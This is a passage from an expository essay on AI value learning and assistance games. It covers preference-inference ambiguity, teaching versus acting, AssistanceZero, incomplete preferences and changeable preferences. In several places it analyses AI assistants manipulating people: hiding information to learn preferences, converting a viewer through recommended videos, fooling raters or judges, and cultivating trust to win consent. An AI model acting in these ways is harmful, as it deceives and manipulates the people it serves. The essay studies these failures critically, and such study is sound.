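Armstrong accepted the observation. He and Mindermann had already concluded that people must share some normative assumptions, and he now suggested that these come from evolution, which gave people much the same mental mechanisms for interpreting others. On his account, Nora also uses these mechanisms to interpret herself, which is why she tends to agree with those who watch her. But they work well only in fairly typical situations and differ somewhat between cultures, so he thought people could rely on them with one another but shouldn't expect them to guide a machine that might transform the world.

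One reader replied that the same proof would show that computers have no files. Someone could simulate a computer's circuits completely without mentioning files, just as they could describe Nora's behavior completely without mentioning values, but files are still a useful way to describe what a computer does. Armstrong liked the comparison. It suggests that values can be real without being visible in the raw data. However, engineers agreed on what counts as a file before they built the machine, and there is no agreed definition of a value that a program could apply.

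In the psychology experiments reported in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, participants saw other people's choices and judged what those people liked. A model that works backward from choices to preferences predicted their judgments well. The participants did not expect the people they judged to choose perfectly, and they apparently used something like Russell's rule, which treats choices as good but fallible evidence of preferences. The experiments show how people reach such judgments, but not that the judgments are correct.

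*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility for how easily a machine could acquire the same assumptions. In the optimistic one, people label a few examples as preferences, beliefs or biases, and the machine learns the distinction well enough to understand what people have written about it. It can then use psychology papers, novels and encyclopedias as evidence about what people value and where they go wrong. Before it learns the distinction, it can treat these texts only as more human behavior. For example, it could predict that someone would write a paper about procrastination without learning from it that procrastination is a mistake.

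He illustrated the difficulty with a saying attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. A sensible reader asks whether the quotation is genuine, what Herodotus had lived through and how far he was exaggerating, rather than taking the saying as an exact ranking. To answer those questions, she draws on what she already knows about people.

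In the pessimistic version, a few labels don't help because biases and preferences aren't clearly separate categories. Armstrong argued that anchoring, the bias in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, is formally very close to a taste. Racial bias and the illusion of control look very different from anchoring and from each other. Some biases may thus have more in common with preferences than with other biases. The machine would then sort the labeled examples correctly but go wrong on new ones. Greater intelligence wouldn't fix this, since there would be no clear boundary to discover.

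Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's essay, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. People are usually less short-sighted when they judge a choice than when they make it. If Nora drinks coffee at ten but disapproves of the habit at noon, and her underlying preferences are the same at both times, some bias must explain the difference. Martin thought this would reduce the number of assumptions a machine needs, without eliminating them. The comparison shows there is a mistake, but someone still has to decide whether it lies in the drinking or in the disapproval, since Nora may have just absorbed other people's views about caffeine.

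### Do language models supply the missing assumptions?

Large language models learn from the writing that Armstrong had in mind, so they are the obvious candidates for his optimistic case. Their answers plainly draw on a lot of information about human error. For example, any current model's answer to a question about a smoker who keeps meaning to quit will mention addiction. It is less clear whether the models can apply this information to a particular person's behavior.

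Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested part of this on more than 10,000 human decisions. They compared 120 pairs of models, each consisting of a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version trained further to respond in ways people prefer. In games with several rounds of bargaining, persuasion or negotiation, the base models were better at predicting people's choices by a ratio of nearly ten to one. The further training improved predictions in simple one-shot games, in choices between lotteries and in the first round of the longer games, when the players had no history with each other. The researchers conclude that this training biases models toward what people ought to do according to theory, so the models miss retaliation, returned favors and other reactions to earlier events.

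This tested how well models predict choices, and a model can predict choices accurately while inferring preferences very badly, as the mazes showed. But the result does bear on which model a designer should use. A robot that interprets Nora's behavior needs an accurate account of what people do, and the models that companies offer as assistants seem to have lost some of that accuracy. The robot also needs an account of which of her acts are mistakes. Game theory's recommendations are a poor substitute for that account, because a person who punishes an unfair offer at her own expense may be doing exactly what she values.

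Another approach is to show people what has been inferred about them. The method in *From Weights to Words* (2026) infers a profile of a person's preferences that she can then correct. In direct comparisons, real participants preferred its profiles to the alternatives. They also judged its predictions more accurate, and using their corrections improved its accuracy further. This is a practical way to avoid the problem of grading, because the person grades the profile herself. It works best for preferences she can recognize. If Nora has persuaded herself that the late cup does her no harm, she will approve a profile that makes the same mistake.

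Researchers can also change the person to suit the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested with human participants whether the preferences people express can be brought closer to what a learning algorithm assumes. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs.) The aim is to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves, but an algorithm that receives only the expressed preferences cannot check whether the underlying ones changed too.

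## Does working with a person reveal more than watching one?

So far, Nora has mostly gone about her life while a robot watched. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem describes this kind of observer. In an assistance game, Nora knows that the robot is learning about her, so she can teach it, and it can ask her questions. The program's defenders expected this interaction to reveal much more than observation alone.

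Speech is the obvious case where working with a person reveals more than watching one. In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell pointed out that standard inverse reinforcement learning doesn't account for it. If Nora says she'd like coffee, a machine that treats her words as ordinary behavior learns only how she likes to talk. To learn that she wants coffee, it has to assume she spoke to affect what it does next.

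### Why a good teacher acts differently

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in 2016 that acting well and teaching well can require different behavior. In their example, Nora makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The robot initially treats every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

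If $\theta$ is 0.49, she very slightly prefers staples. Ignoring the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would learn that she prefers staples, but not how slightly, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth only 1. But a robot that assumes she is ignoring it will conclude that she likes both equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. Making one of each is her best choice whenever 51 is at least as much as both $92\,\theta$ and $92\,(1-\theta)$, that is, when

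$$\tfrac{41}{92} \le \theta \le \tfrac{51}{92}$$

or roughly between 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5.

The researchers then tried teaching in a simulation. A person steers a robot around a grid in which some areas are more rewarding than others. Later the robot starts from a random square and steers itself. Someone who cares only about the reward on her own trip goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns where that area is and little else. The simulated teacher instead chose the path $\tau$ that maximized

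$$\phi(\tau)^{\top}\theta - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\rVert^2$$

The first term is the reward along the path. In the second, $\phi(\tau)$ records how much of each feature the path passes through, and $\phi_\theta$ is what the robot would expect on average from someone with the teacher's preferences. The number $\eta$ sets how much immediate reward the teacher will give up to avoid misleading the robot. In the illustrated example, she visits both good areas. The researchers tested 500 randomly chosen reward functions, with three features and with ten, and the robot earned more reward after a teaching demonstration than after an efficient one.

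The result also depended on how carefully the robot expected the person to choose, and an assumption between random and perfect worked best. If the robot assumed she acted at random, it learned nothing from her. If it assumed she chose perfectly, many different reward functions predicted the same path, so she had no way to show the robot which one was hers.

The teacher in this experiment was an algorithm that knew how the robot learned. Real people don't know this, at least at first. The researchers expected experienced users to discover it and start giving demonstrations designed to teach. A robot that still assumed they were ignoring it would then have the wrong model of them.

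### More kinds of evidence

An engineer's reward function is evidence of what she wants, as in the lava example from *Inverse Reward Design*. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to lava having a reward of 0 and a reward of −100. The engineer's function fits both, so the odds stay even. A shortcut across the lava that saves 5 then has an expected value of −45, and the robot goes around. But if rewards of 100 and −100 were equally likely, the lava's expected reward would be zero and the robot would take the shortcut. The method therefore needs a cautious planner as well as uncertainty.

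An engineer can't list everything a person cares about in advance. In his dissertation, Hadfield-Menell gives general conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete description of someone's preferences leads to unlimited losses, because the machine can keep taking shared resources from whatever the description omits. In theory, one solution is for people to keep revising the description while the machine works, which is a form of interaction.

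The state of a room can also be evidence of what people want. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, start from the fact that people want household robots to change their homes, although most possible changes would make the homes worse. Someone who asks for a clean house can easily forget to say that nothing should get broken. On the podcast TalkRL, Shah described how a robot that knew physics but nothing about people could work out some of this for itself. Vases are easy to knock over and very hard to repair, so an intact vase on a table suggests that somebody wants it that way.

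Suppose the vase in Nora's hall would have a 20 percent chance of breaking each year if she didn't care about it, and a 1 percent chance if she did. If it is still whole after ten years, the probability that she cares rises from 50 to 89 percent, though the robot has never seen her go near it. The paper Shah was discussing, *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, treats this as inverse reinforcement learning with almost all of the record missing. The robot sees only the present state $s$ and adds up the histories that could have led to it:

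$$P(s \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau\ \text{ending in}\ s} P(\tau \mid \theta)$$

When Robin Chauhan, the podcast's host, first saw this work, he wondered about hunger and traffic accidents, which are also part of the world people have made. Shah answered that a robot would see trucks and cargo ships moving food and conclude that people care about eating. But the paper assumes noisy rationality, so the robot might also conclude that Western countries care only slightly whether people elsewhere have food. Shah conceded that this may not be what anyone wanted it to learn, but he thought it was in some sense accurate about what those countries care about, judging by their actions. The same robot would find an unopened packet of decaf at the back of Nora's cupboard and count it as another sign that she values her late coffee.

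The method also has what Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, called a "status quo bias". A robot that assumes people have already arranged the world to suit themselves will tend to leave it as it is, which doesn't help someone who has asked for a clean house. Shah's solution was to use the state of the world only as a starting point and have the robot keep learning in an assistance game.

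The formula for noisy rationality covers all these kinds of evidence because each is a choice the person made from a set of options. When Nora demonstrates a task, her options are all the ways she could have done it, and when she reaches for the off switch, her options are to stop the robot or let it continue. The kind of feedback she gives is also a choice, so it is evidence too. If she could have nudged the robot's arm to the left but cut the power instead, she probably objected to something other than its aim.

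This broader definition of a choice gives a robot far more to learn from, and a mistake that shows up in only one kind of evidence should stand out against the rest. But many mistakes show up in every kind. If Nora's late coffee is a bad habit, it also affects her shopping list and the state of her cupboards.

### Planning to ask

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares assistance games with the two-stage design researchers often have in mind, in which one module works out what a person wants and another acts on the result. In an assistance game, a single system does both, and asking a question is one of the actions it can plan.

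On TalkRL, Shah explained the difference using the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office and it can't talk to her. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the sensible plan is to make the crust, wait for her to come home, ask about the filling and then finish the pie. The two-module system can't form this plan because it assigns asking questions and making crusts to separate modules.

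Combining reward learning with planning also makes the questions better. A module that only learns a person's reward function might ask when she likes to eat dinner, what color she would paint her house, and where she would hide if Martians landed. All of the answers are relevant to her reward function. A system that also plans its actions can ask about dinner because dinner is coming up. Since Martians probably aren't coming, it can save that question for when the answer becomes useful.

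An agent in an assistance game can also help while it is still learning. If it sees someone collecting the ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl and egg beater straight away. The two-module system would have to watch the person make the whole pie first and help the next time.

Shah and colleagues proved that the two-stage design is equivalent to an assistance game split into a communication phase and an action phase. An ideal planner therefore can't do worse without the split. However, their paper covers only ideal planners. Shah said it is about whether the optimal agent is the one people want, not how to build it.

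The Martian question bears on the dispute over inferring complete preferences. A robot that plans its questions has to learn only people's preferences about the things its plans affect. These are a small part of their preferences for a kitchen robot, but would be a very large part for a machine that could redesign a city. Many of the useful questions for that machine to ask would be ones nobody had ever thought about.

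Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained an assistant alongside an agent that knew the task. The two developed ways to share information, seek it and answer questions. The assistant could also learn from a human user, and the pair performed significantly better than a human working alone.

### When a helpful machine hides something

A robot can also learn about someone by keeping information from her. Suppose Nora is choosing between two bags of coffee, and the better-tasting one costs 1 less. She will buy it whether she cares about taste or price, so the robot doesn't learn which matters to her. But it will soon have to order a year's supply from brands where the better coffee costs more. The right order is worth 10 to her and the wrong one is worth nothing, so if the robot thinks taste and price are equally likely to be what she cares about,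 the expected value of its order is 5.

Now suppose the robot covers the price tags. If she cares about taste, she still picks the better bag. If she cares about price, she has to guess, and half the time she picks the other bag, from which the robot learns what she cares about. The expected value of the big order rises to 7.5, while she loses only 0.25 on average from the occasional bad bag. An assistant whose only objective is to serve her therefore hides the prices.

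Emmons, Oesterheld, Conitzer and Russell studied such cases in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* and proved that the best possible assistant sometimes has to interfere with what a person sees. One reason, as in this example, is to find out what the person prefers when she considers only the immediate outcome. That reason disappears if she can tell the assistant her preferences, or if she takes into account that it learns from her choices. If Nora said that price matters to her, the robot would get the full 10 without covering anything. Emmons and colleagues also found that random errors in a person's choices can give the assistant a separate reason to interfere.

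So interaction solves this problem if it is good enough. But a robot with only a crude way of asking questions may have reasons to manipulate the person whose choices it is testing, and she may never find out.

### How far have researchers solved the games?

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. *AssistanceZero*, by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues including Russell and Dragan, moved to a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The game takes place in a version of Minecraft, a video game about building things out of blocks. The players build a house from a blueprint that only the person can see. Either player can move, place a block or break one. Both gain a point for each change that brings the building closer to the blueprint and lose one for each change that takes it further away.

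The team first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It easily built a house it knew. When it didn't know the house, most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build little or nothing. Even after careful tuning, it built only 7 percent of the house. One adjustment, rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself, helped slightly, but the researchers warned that it could be dangerous, because such an assistant might stop the person from building in order to do the work itself.

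AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero uses these predictions to compare possible moves. Working with the same simulated person, this assistant built 27 percent of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158.

The simulated person turned out to matter a great deal. The researchers built eight versions and trained an assistant with each. The two that played to maximize reward, one of them close to noisy rationality, predicted real players badly and produced the worst assistants. The best versions combined planning with imitation of real players, based on 18 recorded sessions with five people. Laidlaw and colleagues used one of these for their main comparison and then tested the assistants on 16 real players:

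| Assistant | Actions the simulated person took | Share of the house the assistant built | Real players' rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Trained to predict people's next moves | 240 | 2% | not tested |
| Trained further to imitate an expert helper | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

The real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it handled corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the player broke one block off the top, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

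This is the best evidence that the games can produce useful assistants. But the players didn't have to work out what they wanted, because the blueprint was on the screen. The blueprint also let the researchers score the assistant's guesses. The assistant knew exactly how a blueprint determined the score, so it had to learn which house the player wanted but not what makes a house good.

A July 2026 paper, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, offers guarantees for a different version of the game, with many short rounds. In each round, the person sees her current preference and acts, and the assistant responds. The researchers, again including Russell, measure how far the pair falls short of a fraction $\alpha$ of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight:

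$$R_T = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi_H, \pi_A) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\big(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}\big)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$. With $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, their algorithms keep the total shortfall to roughly $T^{3/4}$ after $T$ rounds. The shortfall per round therefore shrinks toward zero, and halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the two players agree in advance on a code that links sequences of her actions to policies for the assistant, halving the shortfall per round takes only about four times as many. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63 percent unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

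This guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too. She has to simulate a planner that chooses policies for both players, then carry out her part. Few people would do this in an everyday task like making breakfast. The assistant also sees the reward after every round, whereas in the original game it sees only states and actions. If it could observe how much Nora valued each outcome, it would already have the information that Armstrong and Mindermann say behavior can't provide.

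### How this compares with training today

Companies train their assistants differently. *AssistanceZero* describes the dominant recipe in 2025 as pretraining on large amounts of data, fine-tuning on examples of good responses, and then applying RLHF or one of its variants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, also from July 2026, still presents approval of a model's outputs, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers, as the conventional signal.

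The people who give these ratings stand outside the task and judge the results. If a response fools them, training rewards it. They also usually judge one response at a time, so a clarifying question that would later save Nora an hour may look worse than a confident guess. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how an assistance game could replace this stage. One language model would simulate a person with a written task, the assistant would talk with it for as long as needed, and another model would then judge whether the task was done. A coding assistant could face tests that the person can't see, which would give it an incentive to look for bugs the person hasn't noticed.

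The sketch addresses real faults in RLHF. But it requires someone to write down each task, so it would train a model to discover limited goals of a kind its designers can already describe. An assistant that gains nothing by fooling the simulated person might also still gain by fooling the judge, although the researchers expect it to be harder to deceive an equally powerful judge that knows the task.

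Shah complicated the comparison on TalkRL by distinguishing how people train a system from how the trained system behaves. Developers could use human ratings to produce a model that asks good questions and tracks what it doesn't know, as an assistance game requires. They could also call their training an assistance game and get a network that does neither.

Hadfield-Menell was cautious about this well before AssistanceZero. He told Filan that assistance games were "first and foremost" an analytical tool that lets researchers state assumptions about a person and a machine precisely and see what follows. He thought systems built this way would have practical benefits in the short term, but that building them with 2021 technology would not by itself meaningfully reduce the risk of AI destroying humanity. A dangerously capable system would need to track uncertainty about objectives far better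 than existing methods could. The theory could still show which designs were likely to fail and where researchers should invest, starting with better estimates of uncertainty.

### What if she isn't teaching?

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* contains the clearest example of a robot learning from being taught what it fails to learn from watching. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes and have one block each left to place. The first shape needs both blocks at the side. The second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns a point and each incorrect block loses one. The robot assigns a 25 percent probability to the first shape.

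Suppose she wants the first shape and puts her block at the side. A robot that assumes she is simply building expects her to do this every time she wants the first shape and half the time she wants the second. Its probability for the first shape rises to only 40 percent, so it still acts as if she wants the second and puts its block on top. If she starts on top instead, the robot is certain that she wants the second shape, so she can't get the first shape with either move.

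A teacher can fix this without making the result any worse. She always starts on top when she wants the second shape, which leaves the side as a signal for the first. A robot that expects this can immediately tell which shape she wants. Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac prove in the paper that if every goal in a game has its own signal that doesn't worsen the result, the person and robot need only one round of reasoning about each other to do as well as possible. A computer can find this solution about as quickly as if the robot already knew the goal. Lazarski and Fisac tested the method only on this block-building example, and acknowledge that many games don't have such signals.

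Earlier researchers had questioned whether robots should rely on people to teach, because the robot may be wrong about whether they are doing so. The block example shows what is at stake. These are the average points for each combination:

| | She is teaching | She is simply building |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes she is simply building | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Robot assumes she is teaching | 2 | 1.25 |

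In the bottom right cell, the person sometimes starts the second shape at the side because the starting place makes no difference to her, and the robot mistakes this for a signal. With these numbers, the robot should assume she is teaching only if at least a third of people teach. Lazarski and Fisac reply that such a robot gives people more control even when its model of them is wrong, since she can now get either shape. That is an advantage for someone who knows how to use it, but a person who is simply building doesn't know that the robot treats her first block as a signal.

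Teaching is harder still for people who are finding out what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps someone choose repeatedly among options whose value she is still learning. Methods that assume she already knows her preferences can fail. According to Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, the two can learn as well as possible if she uses her choices purely as messages to the robot, but they can do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes those messages differently from how she encodes them.

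The office supplies example shows how this can happen. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.9, so Nora much prefers paperclips. In the ordinary arrangement, she makes two paperclips, the robot makes 90 more, and the total is worth 82.8 to her. In a reversed arrangement, two staples mean "make paperclips", so she makes two staples, the robot makes 90 paperclips, and the total is worth 81.2. Neither player would gain by abandoning the reversed arrangement alone, so it is also an equilibrium. If she uses the reversed arrangement while the robot uses the ordinary one, they make 92 staples, worth 9.2 to her.

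Nobody would use the reversed code in practice, because people who make staples normally want staples. That assumption about people isn't part of the game, but Lazarski and Fisac's method includes it explicitly. The method starts with a person who acts on her preferences and ignores the robot, then moves to a person who teaches a robot that expects this behavior, and finally to a robot that understands the teacher. The first step is close to Russell's minimal rationality.

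Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, since a reversed planner with reversed preferences would give the same lessons and the same answers. Interaction removes a different kind of ambiguity, which arises because the robot has seen Nora in too few situations or because several actions suit her equally well. Most of what a household robot doesn't know about her is probably of this kind.

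Interaction also lets her tell the robot things it might never learn by watching, such as that every morning she regrets the coffee she drank at ten the night before. But she can't teach it about a mistake she doesn't know she is making. If she has never connected the coffee with her bad nights, she may carefully teach the robot to bring her a cup at ten.

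## Do people have complete preferences to infer?

Every method described so far assumes that Nora has a reward function, even if it is hard to find. In the assistance game, one value of $\theta$ is drawn at random before play begins, and Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity is about which value was drawn. Some critics doubt that there is a $\theta$ to find. They make three claims that are easy to confuse: that people can't rank some options at all, that people's preferences change and a machine can change them, and that preferences are the wrong standard for what is good for people. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others.

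### Options that nobody can rank

A person's preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Anyone with a utility function has complete preferences, because the function assigns each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or unequal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a choice where preferences seem incomplete. Someone can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither without being indifferent. If she were indifferent, a small bonus such as a free flight would decide it, and it probably wouldn't. Options like these are *incomparable*. The paper cites experiments suggesting that people do have such gaps in their preferences.

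One traditional reply is that gaps in preferences are irrational because a trader could exploit them. Suppose Nora can't rank staying against emigrating. The trader lets her swap staying for emigrating, then swap emigrating for staying with $1,000 less. If she can't rank that pair either, she may accept both swaps and end up $1,000 poorer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with a rule from recent decision theory, which is never to accept an option worse than one already turned down. Nora has already given up staying, so she refuses to stay with $1,000 less. Incomplete preferences therefore don't have to make people exploitable.

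Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, uses incompleteness as an objection to assistance games. Every value of $\theta$ in the standard game is a complete ranking, so the robot is uncertain about which ranking Nora has but gives zero probability to her lacking a complete one. That is misspecification, and Russell's own rule against zero probabilities would forbid it. Spizzirri considers Russell's design a real improvement on a fixed objective. The objection relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure. If Berlin was right, the utility function the robot is estimating doesn't exist.

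Hard choices are weaker evidence of incomplete preferences than they seem, because ignorance could also explain them. Russell didn't know whether he would like durian, but he could have found out by tasting it. Nora may just not know how she would feel about living abroad. Someone who hasn't discovered her preference can behave exactly like someone who has none, so a robot couldn't easily tell the two apart by watching.

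### What should a machine do with a hard choice?

One group of researchers has changed the assistance game to allow for such gaps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* keeps the robot's uncertainty but lets a person have several utility functions that she doesn't combine into one. Suppose Nora has a job offer abroad, and cares about her career and about living near her mother. Out of ten, her options score:

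| Option | Career | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in her present job | 4 | 9 |
| Take the job abroad | 9 | 3 |
| Take the same job through an agency, with less pay and less leave | 8 | 2 |

A robot that assumes a single utility function has to combine the columns. With equal weights, staying scores 6.5 and the job abroad 6, so the robot lets the offer lapse. If career gets 55 percent of the weight, the job abroad wins by 0.05 and the robot accepts it, though Nora has never settled on either weighting.

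Asking her to pick doesn't solve this if she has to name a winner. The paper assumes that a person in this position weighs the columns a little differently each time. If Nora's weight on career averages one half, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the probability that she says "stay" is about

$$\Phi\left(\frac{6.5-6}{0.1\times|(4-9)-(9-3)|}\right)=\Phi(0.45)\approx 0.68$$

where $\Phi$ converts a distance along a bell curve into a probability. The denominator grows with the conflict between the columns. She never picks the agency over the direct offer, which beats it in both columns, but she reverses herself about the move a third of the time. A robot that assumes one utility function sees these reversals as errors. It then trusts her judgment less and stops deferring to her sooner, although she has made no mistake. The paper makes the same complaint about the training of language models,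 where the people who compare two answers usually have to pick one.

Its remedy is to let Nora say she can't choose and have the robot learn both columns. In one simulation, a program recovered two hidden utility functions from 100 such choices, up to changes of scale that don't affect the choices.

A robot that knows the table should rule out the agency. It has no basis for preferring staying to leaving, so it shouldn't quietly arrange either. It can look up the cost of flights home, ask the employer for more time and help renew her passport, all of which keep both options open. Then it should tell her what it has found and leave the decision to her.

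The paper's theorem supports only part of this advice. It proves that if Nora is rational, no alternative beats deferring to her. But here deferring doesn't beat the alternatives either. Suppose she turns down anything that isn't better in both columns. Deferring then gives her 4 and 9, while accepting the job without her knowledge gives her 9 and 3, and neither result is better in both. In the paper, a robot facing incomparable actions does nothing, which is sensible but is a separate rule from the theorem. And if Nora also makes random errors while the robot is certain of her utilities, deferring is again worse than not deferring. Allowing for incomparable options keeps the robot from inferring errors she didn't make, but it doesn't help when she does make them.

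Spizzirri argues that designs like this only postpone the weighing. When the machine has to act, it must use a hidden weighting, pick arbitrarily or ask a person, and nobody can answer a question about every such choice. Asking is right for Nora's job, but the objection is much more serious for a machine that runs a city, where almost every decision trades one thing people value for another. Waiting can also amount to a choice. If the employer won't extend the deadline, a robot that waits has in effect kept Nora at home.

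Conflict between people has the same form. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a machine's utility function must be a weighted sum of people's utility functions, $w_1U_1 + \dots + w_nU_n$, if everyone has complete preferences that obey expected utility theory, everyone shares the same beliefs, and the machine also obeys the theory and respects every unanimous preference. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, and nobody's behavior reveals them. In Rohin Shah's summary of *Human Compatible*, Harriet is running late for a meeting with Ivan, so a machine that serves only her arranges for him to be even later. A machine that serves both needs to know how much weight to give his time relative to hers. Russell told Quanta Magazine that his gut feeling was that programmers could give harmful preferences less weight, but they would be choosing those weights rather than inferring them.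 So a group has no single ranking to infer until someone chooses the weights, and if its members' preferences are incomplete, the $U_i$ don't exist either.

### Preferences that the machine can change

Suppose Nora tells the robot one morning to refuse her coffee after six, whatever she says later, and at ten that night she orders a cup. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with a similar case, in which a woman asks her assistant to refuse her unhealthy food and later wants a burger. Russell and Dragan are among the co-authors, so this criticism comes from within the assistance-game program.

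Their model replaces the fixed $\theta$ with one that can change at every step:

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

This is the probability of the next situation and the person's next reward function, given the present ones and the machine's action $a_t$. The action can therefore change what she wants.

In their main example, a recommendation system can show a viewer conspiracy videos or leave him alone. The videos turn him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and he stays one only while they continue. He values the two actions like this:

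| | Leave him alone | Show him the videos |
|---|---|---|
| As he is now | 10 | −100 |
| As a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximizes the total of his ratings, each given at the time. Over $H$ steps, leaving him alone earns $10H$, and showing him the videos throughout earns $-100 + 100(H-1)$. Leaving him alone gives the higher total over two steps (20 to 0), but the videos do over three (100 to 30). A system that plans at least three steps ahead therefore converts him without making any error about what he wants at any moment, though he would have hated the idea beforehand.

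Going by what the viewer wanted at the start would fix this case, but Carroll and colleagues give another example with exactly the same numbers. A tired woman is scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged, but she will be glad of it once she has some energy. Many people would want the machine to leave the viewer alone and nudge the woman, but no rule that uses only the numbers can do both. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that complete knowledge of someone's behavior doesn't determine her preferences, and these examples show that even knowing her preferences at every moment wouldn't determine what the machine should do.

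Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's judgments count:

| Whose judgment counts | What happens to the viewer | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| His, at each moment | The system converts him | It pays to make people easier to please |
| His, at the end | The system converts him | Nothing he wanted earlier counts |
| His, at the start | The system leaves him alone | Someone already converted can never change his mind |
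| His, as he would have developed without the system | The system leaves him alone | It can't help him develop any better than that |
| His, at each moment, but the system may not alter how he develops | The system leaves him alone | Often it can do nothing useful |
| His, right now, ignoring the future | The system leaves him alone | Clickbait wins |
| That of one version of him, which the designers choose | It depends on their choice | The designers may choose badly |
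| That of every version he could become, none of which may end up worse off than without the system | The system leaves him alone | Often it can only do nothing |

A machine that follows a person's initial wishes can even change him into someone who rejects them. For example, a man might want above all to be a poet but dislike the life once he had it. A machine that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, unhappy. The last rule, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, avoids this, but it also forbids nudging the woman on the couch.

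A defender could answer that Nora's complete preferences rank whole futures, including what she becomes in them, so one fixed function could cover all her changes. This is mathematically correct, since Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has chosen a rule for judging whole histories, an ordinary fixed reward function can express it. But the proof doesn't help with the original difficulty, which was choosing the rule. They question whether a person has a "true reward function" of this kind, and doubt that anyone could find it if she did. Researchers would have to correct for all her biases or question her in an ideal state of mind, fully informed and perfectly calm, that nobody reaches.

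### The book's answer

*Human Compatible* had already raised these problems. According to Shah's summary, one is whether a machine should serve the *experiencing self*, which lives through a vacation hour by hour, or the *remembering self*, which judges it afterwards. A rainy week that ends with one wonderful evening might be miserable to live through but remembered as a great success. Another is whether a machine should go by someone's current preferences when it can predict that those preferences will change.

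Russell suggests that machines learn *meta-preferences*, which he described to Quanta Magazine as "preferences about what kinds of preference-change processes might be acceptable or unacceptable." The viewer might object to a machine that feeds him videos until he believes them, while the woman on the couch might approve of a trainer that nags. The identical numbers omit this information, and Carroll and colleagues agree that machines would benefit from having it.

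Spizzirri replies that meta-preferences are values too, so they will conflict, and settling those conflicts takes further preferences, without end. This reply seems hasty, because a machine needs only to rule out the worst ways of changing a person, not rank them all. People probably agree more about deception than about how to live. The greater difficulty is that a machine can also influence meta-preferences. Spizzirri describes an assistant that cultivates its users' trust until they consent to things they would once have refused. A converted viewer may likewise approve of how he was converted, so someone still has to decide whether to ask him before or after the conversion.

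Incomplete preferences could help here if the *machine* has them. An assistant that earns a score on every task has a reason to steer Nora toward requests that are easy to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest an assistant that ranks one outcome above another only if she gives the same instructions at the same times in both. If she asks for a vacation, it tries to book a good one. But it has no preference between a future in which she asks for a vacation and one in which she asks for a sandwich, so it has no reason to talk her into the sandwich. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

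### Are preferences the right standard?

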